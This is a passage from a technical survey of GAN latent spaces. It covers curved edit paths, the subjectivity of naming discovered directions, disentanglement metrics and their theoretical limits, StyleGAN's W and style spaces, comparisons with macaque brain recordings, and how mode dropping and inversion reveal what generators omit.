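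Peebles and colleagues added the penalty to the training of Progressive GANs. When the training set mixed photographs and line drawings of shoes, a single coordinate controlled which kind of image the network produced, with drawings below zero and photographs above. On synthetic scenes with four independent properties (an object's colour, its shape and its position along two axes), six of the 12 coordinates controlled these properties and the other six had almost no effect.

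With two objects, however, one coordinate changed the colours of both, although the colours were independent in the training data. A coordinate can meet the penalty's condition and still control two things, as long as its effect on each doesn't depend on the other coordinates. Image quality was also worse with the penalty. On the shoes, the FID was 17.3 after fine-tuning with the penalty and 10.8 after the same amount of extra training without it.

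The penalty can also find directions in a generator that has already been trained. Peebles and colleagues kept BigGAN's weights fixed and trained only a matrix of perpendicular directions. They found directions for rotation and zoom in pictures of golden retrievers, though extreme zooms also changed the background. For lighting, colour and background removal, some of BigGAN's original latent coordinates worked better than any of the learned directions. Background removal may therefore have been easier to find than Voynov and Babenko's discovery suggested.

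### Curved paths

All the directions so far, apart from some of LatentCLR's, are straight lines. WarpedGANSpace (2021) replaces them with curves. As *ContraCLIP* (2022) describes it, the method learns K functions of the form

$$f(z) = \sum_{i} \Big( e^{-\gamma_i \lVert z - q_i \rVert^2} - e^{-\gamma_i \lVert z + q_i \rVert^2} \Big)$$

Each term of $f$ is a hill centred on $q_i$ and a pit centred on $-q_i$, and $\gamma_i$ sets how narrow they are. An edit moves the code uphill in small steps, recomputing the slope $\nabla f(z)$ at each one, so different starting codes follow different curves. When $\gamma_i$ is very small, a term is close to $4\gamma_i\,q_i^Tz$, whose slope points along $q_i$ everywhere, so straight directions are a special case. Training adjusts the hills and pits so that a network can identify from the pictures which path produced a change, much as Voynov and Babenko do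 for straight lines.

How much a curved path can improve on a straight one depends on how much the geometry varies across the latent space. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in variational autoencoders for faces and house numbers, and straight latent lines there stayed close to the shortest paths between pictures. Wang and Ponce's correlations of almost 0.9 for StyleGAN's W also seem to support straight directions, though their measure compares the strengths of effects. If "rotate the head" and "change gender" have similar strength, the two could swap directions from one face to the next without lowering the correlation.

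*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) concludes that StyleGAN2's W is warped as a whole. Its method computes new directions at each latent code instead of using one set everywhere. In steps of up to 12 units along the first ten directions, these local directions kept faces more stable than those of GANSpace or SeFa, even when the path was straight. When the path also followed the changing directions, the faces rarely collapsed. The difference is smaller for short edits, which suggests that W is flat enough for a fixed direction to work near the starting code, but not far from it.

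When Jahanian and colleagues used curved paths instead of straight ones in BigGAN, the correlation between variety in the training photographs and how far they could change a picture rose to 0.60 for zoom and 0.49 for horizontal shifts, but fell to 0.49 for brightness. Here too, some of the limits on geometric edits may have come from the straight paths rather than the generator.

Curved paths are harder to interpret than straight directions. A researcher can test a straight direction by applying the same vector to many faces and checking whether it has the same effect on each. A curve has no single vector to test, and a flexible enough curve can change different faces in different ways. LatentCLR's neural-network version, which computes a separate step for each code, produced three different kinds of smile.

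### The naming problem

The main objection to the methods in this section is that they leave the naming to a person, and with enough candidates, some will look meaningful by chance. Härkönen and colleagues found their edits by moving sliders in a program that lets the user choose a component and a first and last layer. A StyleGAN with 512 components and 18 layers has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, and so 87,552 possible edits, even before the user chooses how far to move. A gallery of good edits shows that they exist, but not that a typical component means anything. Voynov and Babenko's raters accepted 29% of random directions in Progressive GAN, so a long enough search through random vectors would also produce a gallery.

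A fairer measure includes every direction and compares the method with a simple alternative. Few papers provide both.

| Study | Judges | Directions judged | Found meaningful | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voynov and Babenko, BigGAN | 11 specialists | All 120 | 69% | 66% for coordinate axes |
| Shen and Zhou, cars, later layers | 10 annotators | Top 50 | 34 directions | None |
| Yüksel and colleagues, BigGAN | 100 online workers | All 32 | 45% "yes", 31% "maybe" | None |

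The figures in the last two rows may be misleading. Shen and Zhou report that 34 directions were meaningful but only 22 caused an obvious change. A direction that changes nothing visible seems unlikely to be meaningful, so the two counts may be swapped in the published caption. Yüksel and colleagues conclude that people found more than 80% of their directions meaningful, but they counted every answer other than "no". On average, participants gave a plain "yes" to 14.37 of the 32 directions.

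Even a name that fits every picture a person inspected can be too broad. GANSpace's "wrinkles" edit ages adults but hardly changes a child's face, and its lipstick edit has little or no effect on men. One BigGAN direction makes pictures bluer, which looks like winter in some categories and night in others. An edit that makes cars sportier also puts them on an open road, perhaps because advertisements show sports cars there. These failures reveal correlations in the training photographs that nobody had set out to look for, but they also show that a name needs testing on new pictures, just as a unit's label does.

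ContraCLIP keeps the curved paths of WarpedGANSpace but trains each one to follow the difference between two contrasting sentences, as measured by CLIP. The sentences describe each path in advance, so no one has to name it after training. Unlike a search without labels, however, the method can find only changes that someone has specified.

### A test on chest scans

These methods suit medical images because labeling such images takes radiologists' time. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) trained a DCGAN and a variational autoencoder, both with 32-dimensional latent codes, on 246,016 slices from the chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. They then used Voynov and Babenko's method to look for 32 or 100 directions, with several versions of the guessing network.

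The same eight kinds of direction appeared in both models: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size and position along the length of the body. The last is the most interesting because the models were trained only on separate flat slices, with no information about their order, yet moving along this direction turns a slice into one from higher or lower in the chest. Since the same directions appeared in two different kinds of model, they are less likely to be accidents of one training run.

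The guessing network's accuracy was again a poor measure of quality. It recognised 98% to 99% of the autoencoder's directions and 86% to 95% of the GAN's, although the autoencoder's images were much worse, with an FID of 93.9 compared with 33.4. Schön and colleagues point out that they had no independent way to decide when to stop training or which version to prefer.

They also left out directions that were too entangled to name. The first author, who has no formal training in reading medical images, did the labelling. The scans came from diagnosis and screening for lung cancer, but none of the eight directions concerns disease. Small growths may have been lost when the researchers shrank each slice to 128 by 128 pixels, or the models may never have learned to generate them. One of the unnamed directions may also have changed something clinically important that a radiologist would have noticed.

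## Disentanglement, and which latent space has most of it

An age edit that also adds glasses is a sign of entanglement, but one edit is weak evidence about a whole latent space. Comparing Z, W, W+ and S requires scores that cover many attributes. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three such scores in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, and Wu and colleagues later applied them to StyleGAN2.

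### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

A code has high disentanglement if each coordinate captures at most one attribute. It has high completeness if each attribute depends on only one coordinate. It has high informativeness if one can predict the attributes accurately from the code.

To compute the scores, one trains a predictor for each attribute and records how heavily it relies on each coordinate. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of coordinate i for predicting attribute j, with N coordinates and K attributes. Then

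$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \quad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i \tilde{P}_{ij}\log_N \tilde{P}_{ij}, \quad \tilde{P}_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}}$$

$D_i$ is 1 if coordinate i matters for only one attribute, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. $C_j$ is 1 if attribute j depends on only one coordinate, and 0 if it depends equally on all of them. The overall disentanglement score weights each coordinate by its share of the total importance, so unused coordinates don't count.

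Three attributes are enough to tell the scores apart. Suppose that faces can have a smile, glasses and grey hair in any combination.

| How the code stores the three attributes | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate for each | 1 | 1 | Perfect |
| One coordinate for each, plus heavy noise | 1 | 1 | Poor |
| Six coordinates, two for each attribute | 1 | 0.61 | Perfect |
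| One coordinate with eight values, one per combination, and two unused | 0 | 1 | Perfect |
| Three coordinates, each equally important for all three | 0 | 0 | Perfect |

With the six-coordinate code, a user has to move two sliders to get a full smile, but neither affects anything else. The eight-valued coordinate has a single slider, which changes the smile, the glasses and the hair together.

The scores also depend on the predictor. Eastwood and Williams tested several codes on 200,000 computer-drawn pictures of a teapot, for which they knew the two viewing angles and the three colour values. When they replaced a linear predictor with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the disentanglement score of a PCA code rose from 0.29 to 0.50. Scores from studies that use different predictors are therefore not comparable.

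### Why images alone cannot settle the question

Suppose that $z_1$ controls how much a generated face smiles and $z_2$ controls its age, and that both come independently from a standard Gaussian. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variance of each new coordinate is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so u also follows a standard Gaussian. A generator that takes u as input can therefore produce the same faces with the same frequencies, like the rotated generator G(Rz) described earlier. But raising $u_1$ by 1 increases both smile and age by 0.71, while raising $u_2$ by 1 increases smile by 0.71 and lowers age by 0.71. Measured against smile and age, disentanglement is 1 for z and 0 for u.

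Nothing in the images makes smile and age the correct pair of attributes. Speakers of a language with words for the qualities that $u_1$ and $u_2$ control would call $u$ disentangled and $z$ entangled.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any code with two or more independent coordinates, whatever their distribution. Their proof converts each coordinate to its percentile and then to the matching value on a bell curve, rotates the result, and reverses the two conversions. The conversions are needed because a rotation alone would noticeably change a uniform distribution, turning a square into a diamond. The new code has exactly the same distribution as the old one, yet every new coordinate depends on every old one, and infinitely many rotations work.

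A method trained only on images cannot distinguish these codes, so it cannot be guaranteed to find the disentangled one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help. The theorem leaves open whether a particular network, trained on a particular kind of image, tends to arrive at a disentangled code anyway. Locatello and colleagues argue that this requires the network to be biased towards certain solutions, and those solutions to match the way the data vary. Labels also avoid the problem, and weaker information, such as the order of frames in a video, can too.

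Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven sets of mostly synthetic images. They used six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths, with 50 random starts per strength. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random start. They found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels. The study included no GANs, but its results are a reason to be careful with any comparison that rests on one trained generator of each kind.

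### InfoGAN

One way to add an assumption is to change the training objective. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) splits the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a short code c meant to carry the main features of the image. In an ordinary GAN, c may have no effect on the image, so InfoGAN rewards the mutual information between the two, which measures how much can be learned about c from the image.

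Computing this exactly would require the true probability of every c given the image. InfoGAN instead trains a network Q to guess c from the image, and uses a lower bound:

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I, \qquad L_I = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\big] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;\, G(z,c))$$

H(c) is the uncertainty about c before seeing the image. The better Q's predictions of c, the closer $L_I$ comes to the true mutual information. Q shares nearly all its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation to training.

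For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues gave c one variable with ten equally likely categories. Its uncertainty is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and the bound quickly reached that value, so the category could be recovered from nearly every image. In an ordinary GAN, the images contained little information about c. When Chen and colleagues added two continuous variables, the categories mostly corresponded to the ten digits, one continuous variable tilted the digit and the other changed its width. After matching each category to a digit, they could use the code to classify real digits with 5% error. The continuous variables still had sensible effects at twice the range used in training.

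Mutual information alone cannot explain these meanings. Replacing c with any invertible mixture of its variables leaves the mutual information unchanged, so a generator that mixed tilt with width could score just as well. Ten categories could also have divided the digits by slant or stroke thickness. Chen and colleagues chose ten because they knew how many digits there are, and digit identity was evidently the easiest ten-way division for the network to draw and recognise. The theorem requires this kind of match between model and data. Voynov and Babenko's guessing network does the same job as Q, but for a generator that is already trained.

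On the teapot pictures, InfoGAN had the highest disentanglement and completeness of the four methods that Eastwood and Williams compared. With the linear predictor, it scored 0.75 for disentanglement and 0.72 for completeness, while an ordinary variational autoencoder scored 0.67 and 0.62. With the random forest, InfoGAN's disentanglement was 0.91 and the best autoencoder's was 0.90, a gap that a different random start might reverse. InfoGAN used three coordinates for the teapot's horizontal angle, which lowers its completeness. This is hard to avoid because the teapot looks the same after a full turn, so a single coordinate on a line would have to jump somewhere.

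### Why W can be straighter than Z

StyleGAN's objective has no term that rewards disentanglement. Karras and colleagues argue that its architecture encourages disentanglement because W is free from a constraint that applies to Z.

Their example is a training set without long-haired men. Every region of Z has some probability under the Gaussian, so if any region represented long-haired men, the generator would sometimes produce them. If one direction in Z controlled masculinity and another controlled hair length, one corner of the plane would represent long-haired men. The map from Z to attributes has to bend to remove that corner. Slanting the two directions towards each other can reproduce a simple correlation, but it would not remove the corner. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can leave the corner empty and keep both directions straight. Karras and colleagues expect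 training to favour this because straight directions should make realistic images easier to generate.

They tested the idea with two measures that work on any generator. Perceptual path length measures how much the image changes along a path between two random codes. If g is the synthesis network, d is a perceptual distance between images and $w_t$ lies a fraction t of the way from $w_1$ to $w_2$, then

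$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(g(w_t),\, g(w_{t+\epsilon})\big)\Big], \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}$$

The distance d is divided by ε² because it grows with the square of a small change. In an entangled space, a feature that neither endpoint has may appear halfway and vanish again, which lengthens the path. In W, a straight path can also cross regions where the mapping network never places a point, so Karras and colleagues repeated the measurement at the endpoints only.

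Linear separability measures how well a flat boundary divides latent codes by attribute. The test uses classifiers for 40 CelebA attributes to label 200,000 generated faces, then discards the less confident half of the labels for each attribute. A linear SVM predicts each remaining label from the code. The score is $\exp(\sum_i H(Y_i \mid X_i))$, where $Y_i$ is the classifier's label for attribute $i$ and $X_i$ is the SVM's prediction. The conditional entropy $H(Y_i \mid X_i)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label once the prediction is known. Lower is better for both measures.

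| Generator | Space | Path length | Path length at endpoints | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, without noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| Style-based, with noise inputs | W | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
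| Final StyleGAN, trained with style mixing | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

Results from the traditional generator are good evidence for the argument. Adding a mapping network made its Z far more entangled, but the new W was less entangled than the original Z on both measures. The synthesis network no longer reads z directly, so Z can become warped to whatever extent the mapping network can undo.

Path length and separability measure different properties, however. Without noise inputs, the style-based generator had a longer full path in W than the traditional generator had in Z, but much better separability. Adding noise inputs more than halved the path length and hardly changed separability. Much of StyleGAN's shorter path may therefore come from moving incidental detail, such as the placement of hairs, out of w.

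Path length also depends on image quality. In a StyleGAN trained on cats, Karras and colleagues found that images with short path lengths around them usually looked right, while those with long ones were often malformed. They suggest that training stretches the regions of latent space that give good images and squeezes bad images into small regions where the picture changes quickly. StyleGAN2 lowered the path length for faces from 212.1 to 145.0, but its training includes a term that rewards smoothness. Both figures were measured on whole images instead of cropped faces. A very low value isn't desirable, since a generator that always drew the same face would have a path length of zero. Researchers still use the measure for other models, as in *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025).

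Neither measure detects whether single coordinates match attributes. Rotating W keeps straight paths straight and flat boundaries flat, so both scores would stay the same even if the rotation mixed every attribute into every coordinate. The scores do show that W has straighter directions for attributes than Z, which is what a method like InterFaceGAN needs. Disentanglement and completeness scores measure how well single coordinates match attributes.

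Even W+, the extension of W, may not be fully disentangled. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021) trained another space in which attributes looked easier to separate with a line. The evidence came partly from t-SNE plots of 2,000 codes, but t-SNE distorts a space to fit it into two dimensions, so a straight gap in the plot may not be straight in the space itself.

### Scores for Z, W, W+ and S

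Wu and colleagues measured disentanglement, completeness and informativeness in a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ faces. They generated 500,000 faces and used the same kind of judge networks to score each one on 40 attributes. They dropped nine attributes, such as baldness, that were too rare or too common. For each of the other 31, they kept the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest, then used half of these faces to train the predictors and half to test them.

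They tested W+ separately, on faces each made from 18 unrelated codes, and only 25 attributes were common enough in these faces to include. The last two rows below can therefore be compared only with each other.

| Space | Disentanglement | Equivalent attributes per coordinate | Completeness | Equivalent coordinates per attribute | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 10.7 | 0.21 | 138 | 0.72 |
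| W | 0.54 | 4.9 | 0.57 | 15 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.87 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| W+ (separate test) | 0.54 | 4.4 | 0.64 | 27 | 0.94 |
| S (separate test) | 0.63 | 3.3 | 0.81 | 5.7 | 0.98 |

The "equivalent" columns roughly convert the average scores into the number of equally important attributes, $K^{1-D}$, or coordinates, $N^{1-C}$, that would produce them. The conversion assumes that Wu and colleagues used the logarithms in Eastwood and Williams's definitions. It matters because completeness depends on the size of the space. For example, an attribute shared equally by ten coordinates scores 0.63 in W, which has 512 coordinates, but 0.75 in S, which has 9088. S still does clearly better after the conversion, but even in S, a typical important coordinate is relevant to more than two attributes.

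StyleGAN2 computes w from z, and s from w, so z already contains everything that w and s contain. Its lower informativeness score of 0.72 can only mean that the information in z is harder for the predictors to extract. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added a separate score for this, called explicitness, which measures how powerful a predictor has to be to read an attribute from a code, and another score for the size of the code. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies the original three scores and explicitness to features found by interpretability methods, so these measures are still used outside GANs.

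Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage of S over W+ to the fact that a coordinate of S scales a single channel, whereas a coordinate of W+ affects all the styles in a layer. Tying each coordinate to one channel also gives S natural axes. If one rotated W, the maps from w to the styles could undo the rotation, and the synthesis network would compute the same images. A rotation of S would mix the strengths of different channels, and no later map could undo it. The architecture thus supplies the kind of built-in assumption that the theorem requires, but it doesn't guarantee that a channel matches anything people have a word for.

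These scores come from prediction, and a channel can predict an attribute without controlling it. In ordinary images, all 9088 style channels depend on the same 512 numbers, so many of them are correlated. A predictor might rely on one of several correlated channels and ignore the rest, which would raise completeness. Using unrelated codes for different layers breaks many of these correlations, and the scores for S were lower in that test. The test also used different images and attributes, which may also explain the drop.

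### Channels that affect one region

To find out what a channel controls, one has to change it. Wu and colleagues computed the gradient of the image with respect to each style channel, which shows where the picture would respond to a small change. They reduced this gradient map to 32 by 32 cells and compared it with a segmentation of the face. For channel u and region c, with gradient map $G_u$ and region mask $M_c$, the overlap score is

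$$OC_{u,c} = \frac{\big|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \wedge M_c\big|}{|M_c|^2}$$

The threshold $t_{u,c}$ makes the two masks equal in size. Squaring the denominator gives small regions higher scores. For example, a channel that covers half of a 10-cell mouth scores 0.05, but one that covers half of a 100-cell area of hair scores only 0.005. Wu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 faces. They called a channel locally active if the same region scored highest for most faces and did so at least twice as often as any other region.

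The face model had 6048 channels that scale feature maps, and 1871 of them were locally active. About 35% of these 1871 affected clothes and 21% affected hair. In a car model, 913 of the 5952 channels that scale feature maps were locally active, and in a bedroom model, 421 of 5376 were. The face model also had 3040 channels that control the conversion to colours, and none of them had local effects.

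Like dissection, the method compares a map with a segmentation mask. But dissection measures where a unit is active, and a gradient measures where the image would change if the channel changed, so a locally active channel has at least a small causal effect on its region. The gradient doesn't show what that effect is, or whether a large step would have the same effect. In the published examples, large steps did change single details. For the ear, separate channels controlled how much of it was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

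Not every locally active channel had a recognisable effect. Wu and colleagues looked at the 20 most localised channels in each of nine regions and judged 103 of the 180 to be meaningful. The share ranged from 19 of 20 for eyebrows to 6 of 20 for eyes and for ears. They call these counts subjective, and some of the channels duplicate each other. The other 1,700 or so locally active channels in the face model are less localised, so a smaller share of them may be meaningful.

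### Channels for named attributes

A user who wants grey hair would rather start from the attribute than search through thousands of channels. Wu and colleagues take some images that have the attribute and standardise each channel's values by its mean and standard deviation over all generated images. For each channel u, let $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ be the mean and standard deviation of these standardised values over the examples. They rank the channels by

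$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

A channel ranks highly if its value is unusual in the examples and consistent across them. If grey-haired people average 2 on a channel with a spread of 0.5, the channel scores 4. With a spread of 2, it would score 1, because its value varies too much among grey-haired people to be specific to them.

For this test, they dropped five of the 31 attributes as too subjective or too close to the typical face. They ranked the channels for the other 26 with 1,000 examples each, then changed the top 30 by hand and looked at the results. For 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick and gender, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself. The top-ranked channel did so for 14 of these 16.

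The count of 16 is approximate. It may be too high, because black hair and blond hair share a channel, the channel listed for hats changes the size of a hat, and the supplement describes the earring channel as entangled with gender. The search also missed the channels for arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows that the search for locally active channels had found.

No single channel controlled the attribute "young", but wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had their own channel. Wu and colleagues explain that these features vary with age, so changing a person's age requires several channels. This could be incomplete disentanglement, since one attribute is spread over several channels, but it could equally mean that S separates features that the CelebA label combines. The completeness score is lower in either case because it is computed from a fixed list of labels. Replacing "young" with "wrinkles"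 in that list might improve the score for S without any change to the generator.

The ranking also needs few examples. In tests with smiles, sideburns and grey hair, Wu and colleagues drew random sets of 10, 20 or 30 images and checked whether a known channel ranked in the top five. With 20 images, it did more than 92% of the time if they searched only the channels active in the relevant region, such as the mouth for a smile. InterFaceGAN uses about 10,000 examples with each attribute and 10,000 without it. This difference in sample size overstates the ranking's advantage, because InterFaceGAN can look for attributes that no single channel controls, and the small-sample test covered only attributes with a known channel.

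### Attribute dependency

Wu and colleagues introduced attribute dependency to compare edits from different methods. It uses each judge's logit, the raw score the network produces before converting it to a probability. They edit faces that show little of the target attribute until the target's logit has changed by a fixed amount, so that a method can't appear cleaner by making weaker edits. They then measure how much the logit of each of the other 30 attributes has changed and divide the change by that logit's usual standard deviation. Mean dependency is the average of the 30 results, and maximum dependency is the largest.

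Mean and maximum dependency can differ greatly. If an edit shifts one other attribute by 0.6 standard deviations and leaves the remaining 29 unchanged, the mean is only 0.02, while the maximum is 0.6. Wu and colleagues used 3,000 faces to compare their single channels with directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN for gender, grey hair and lipstick. Single channels had lower mean and maximum dependency for all three attributes. They also changed the person's identity less, according to a face-recognition network. The comparison provides little evidence about "young" or other attributes that no single channel controls, and the alternatives may do better on those.

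The attribute classifiers are themselves entangled. The lipstick classifier often fails to detect lipstick on men, and the grey-hair classifier can miss grey hair on women, presumably because such faces were rare in the training photographs. Wu and colleagues therefore use the change in a classifier's logit and ignore whether it labels the attribute as present. This helps when comparing the same face before and after an edit, but it doesn't protect the disentanglement scores for Z, W and S, which use the faces with the most extreme classifier outputs as examples. If the clearest cases of lipstick are nearly all women, a channel for gender will seem important for lipstick. Since the same classifiers are used for all three spaces, the order of Z, W and S is probably more reliable than the scores.

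The 40 attributes also describe only faces and a few accessories, so an edit could completely change the background or lighting without affecting attribute dependency much. Hand inspection can catch such changes, but the people who inspected the channels had also designed the method and knew which attribute each channel was supposed to control. A blind test, in which other people describe what changed without knowing the target, would provide stronger evidence.

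### StyleGAN codes and the visual cortex

*Brain2GAN* (Dado, Papale and colleagues, 2024) compared latent spaces by how well each one predicts activity in a macaque's brain, which requires no attribute labels. The macaque viewed 4,000 faces generated by StyleGAN3 and 4,000 varied pictures generated by StyleGAN-XL, a version trained on ImageNet. As it watched, 960 electrodes recorded activity in visual areas V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). V1 responds to simple features such as edges, and IT responds to more complex patterns. Because the pictures came from GANs, the researchers knew the exact z and w behind each one.

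For every electrode, Dado and colleagues fitted three regressions that predicted its activity from z, from w or from CLIP's image vector, and tested them on new pictures. Predictions from w were the most accurate for both faces and varied pictures. For the varied pictures, the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity rose from 0.40 in V1 to 0.47 in V4 and 0.56 in IT. For faces, it was 0.52 to 0.53 in all three areas. They also predicted w from brain activity and passed it to the generator, which produced pictures that resembled what the monkey had seen.

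Dado and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is important for explaining activity in the higher visual areas. Their results support a narrower claim, that brain activity has a simpler relationship with w than with z. Rotating W doesn't change the predictions of this kind of regression, so, like path length and separability, it can't show whether single coordinates match anything. The study didn't test S, where single coordinates matter most. They also mention earlier work in which individual coordinates of a disentangled autoencoder helped explain the responses of single neurons in IT, which is closer to a test of disentanglement as Eastwood and Williams define it.

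Disentanglement is also not necessary for good predictions. The early layers of the classifier VGG-16 predicted the recordings about as well as w did, and its middle and deep layers predicted them better. The mapping network partly turns random numbers into visible features before it outputs w, and that alone could explain w's advantage over z.

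## What the latent space leaves out

Dissection and searches for directions both start from the generator's pictures. If a church generator never draws people, dissection will find no unit for people and no search will find a direction that adds them. Researchers can't tell from either result that the training photographs contained people. To find omissions, they have to compare the generator's pictures with real photographs.

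### Mode dropping

A mode is a cluster of similar images in the training data, such as churches with cars parked outside. Mode dropping means that the generator never produces images from some of these clusters. Mode collapse strictly refers to a more extreme failure, but many papers use the two terms interchangeably.

The GAN objective penalises mode dropping only weakly. Suppose a generator never produces the kinds of image that make up 5% of the training data, but reproduces the other 95% perfectly. Even the best possible discriminator can then be certain only about real images of the missing kinds. Given equal numbers of real and generated images, it would classify 52.5% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

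The generator also gets no direct signal about what is missing, because the training photographs affect it only through the discriminator. If no generated picture resembles a missing kind of picture, the discriminator's response to that kind has little effect on the generator.

Huang and colleagues add that the classic loss only requires the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its images just across that boundary, and nothing forces them to spread out. R3GAN's paired loss in effect keeps a boundary near every real image, and they credit this for the model having produced all 1000 kinds of image in their test. The minibatch statistics in Progressive GAN address the same problem, but on the same kind of data they raised the number of kinds produced only from 857 to 881.

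### Counting missing objects

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) looked for missing objects by running a segmentation network on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs. For each of 336 object classes, the paper compared the average number of pixels the class covers in the two sets. It also summarised the differences in one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD), which uses the FID formula with the pixel counts for each class in place of Inception's features.

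| Bedroom images compared with training photographs | FSD | Objects that appear too little |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, some furniture |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| Another sample of real photographs | 5.57 | – |

The last row shows how large a distance sampling alone can produce, and even StyleGAN's score is well above that. Progressive GANs trained on other scenes also left objects out. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences, the kitchen generator produced too few chairs and stove exhausts, and the living-room generator omitted some coffee tables and ottomans.

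The counts for individual classes show omissions better than the FSD does, because the FSD squares differences in area. If beds shrink from 20% of the average picture to 18%, they add four times as much to the squared difference between the averages as a class that falls from 1% to nothing. A generator could therefore drop many small objects and still have a lower FSD than one that makes beds slightly too small.

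Counting pixels also can't show whether an object is absent or so badly drawn that the segmentation network misses it. To find out, Bau and colleagues looked at how the generator reproduces photographs that contain the missing objects.

### Finding a code for a photograph

Inversion is the search for a latent code from which the generator reproduces a given image x. If ℓ measures the difference between two images, the aim is to find

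$$z^* = \arg\min_z\, \ell(G(z), x)$$

One method, optimisation, starts from some code, generates its picture, measures how far the picture is from x, and uses gradient descent to improve the code. This can be accurate, but it takes many steps per photograph and can get stuck at a code that no small change improves. A faster method is to train an encoder, which outputs a code in a single pass. Encoders tend to be less accurate, especially on photographs unlike those used to train them. A hybrid method uses the encoder's output as the starting point for optimisation.

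Bau and colleagues tried all three on a 15-layer Progressive GAN trained on churches. They used 100 pictures made by the generator, so each had a code that would reproduce it exactly. Optimisation works on small generators such as DCGAN, but here it recovered neither the codes nor the pictures accurately. The encoder and hybrid were only slightly better. With errors this large, a person could be missing from a reconstructed photograph either because the generator cannot draw them or because the method failed to find the right code.

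### Inverting part of the generator

Bau and colleagues made the problem easier by searching for activations r at layer 4 instead of a code z. The later layers f can produce everything that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so the whole generator cannot produce anything that f cannot.

They trained a small network to invert each early layer separately and another to invert f, chained these networks together, and fine-tuned the chain as one encoder. Its output is a rough code $z_0$. Starting from there, they allowed a small correction $\delta_i$ after each of the n early layers $g_i$:

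$$r = \delta_n + g_n(\cdots(\delta_2 + g_2(\delta_1 + g_1(z_0)))), \qquad \min_{\delta}\; \ell(x, f(r)) + \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$$

The second term of the minimisation keeps r close to activations that the early layers could have produced. On generated pictures, the full method recovered both the activations and the pixels with over 99% accuracy.

Reconstructions of real photographs completely left out large human figures and the parallel bars of a fence. The generator drew the scene as though the people weren't there, rather than drawing distorted people that the segmentation network missed. The bedroom generator also turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

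The inference works in only one direction. If a person appears in the reconstruction, the later layers can produce one, but there may be no code z that leads to the necessary activations. Bau and colleagues suggest optimising z to show what the whole generator can do, because every picture found that way is one the generator can produce.

Even a person missing from the reconstruction is strong evidence, not proof, that the generator cannot draw that person. The 99% accuracy was measured on generated pictures, for which the encoder's first guess is already good. With an unfamiliar photograph, the best activations may be far from the first guess, and the penalty on δ tends to keep the search close to it. This is less of a concern because the two tests agree, since the church generator also draws too few people in its ordinary output.

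### Cars from a face generator

A generator can produce images unlike any it normally generates if the search for latent codes is less restricted. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) used optimisation to find latent codes that would reproduce 25 images in a StyleGAN trained only on human faces. Searching in W gave poor results, but searching in W+, which has a separate code for each of the 18 layers, gave good reconstructions of faces and reasonable ones of cats, dogs, paintings and cars.

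The codes for these other images lay far from ordinary codes. Abdal and colleagues started every search from the average face's code and measured how far each resulting code was from it.

| Image | Distance from the average code | Remaining error (× 10⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 30.7 | 0.31 |
| Cat | 70.9 | 0.75 |
| Dog | 74.8 | 0.92 |
| Car | 82.5 | 1.39 |
| Painting | 103.6 | 3.53 |

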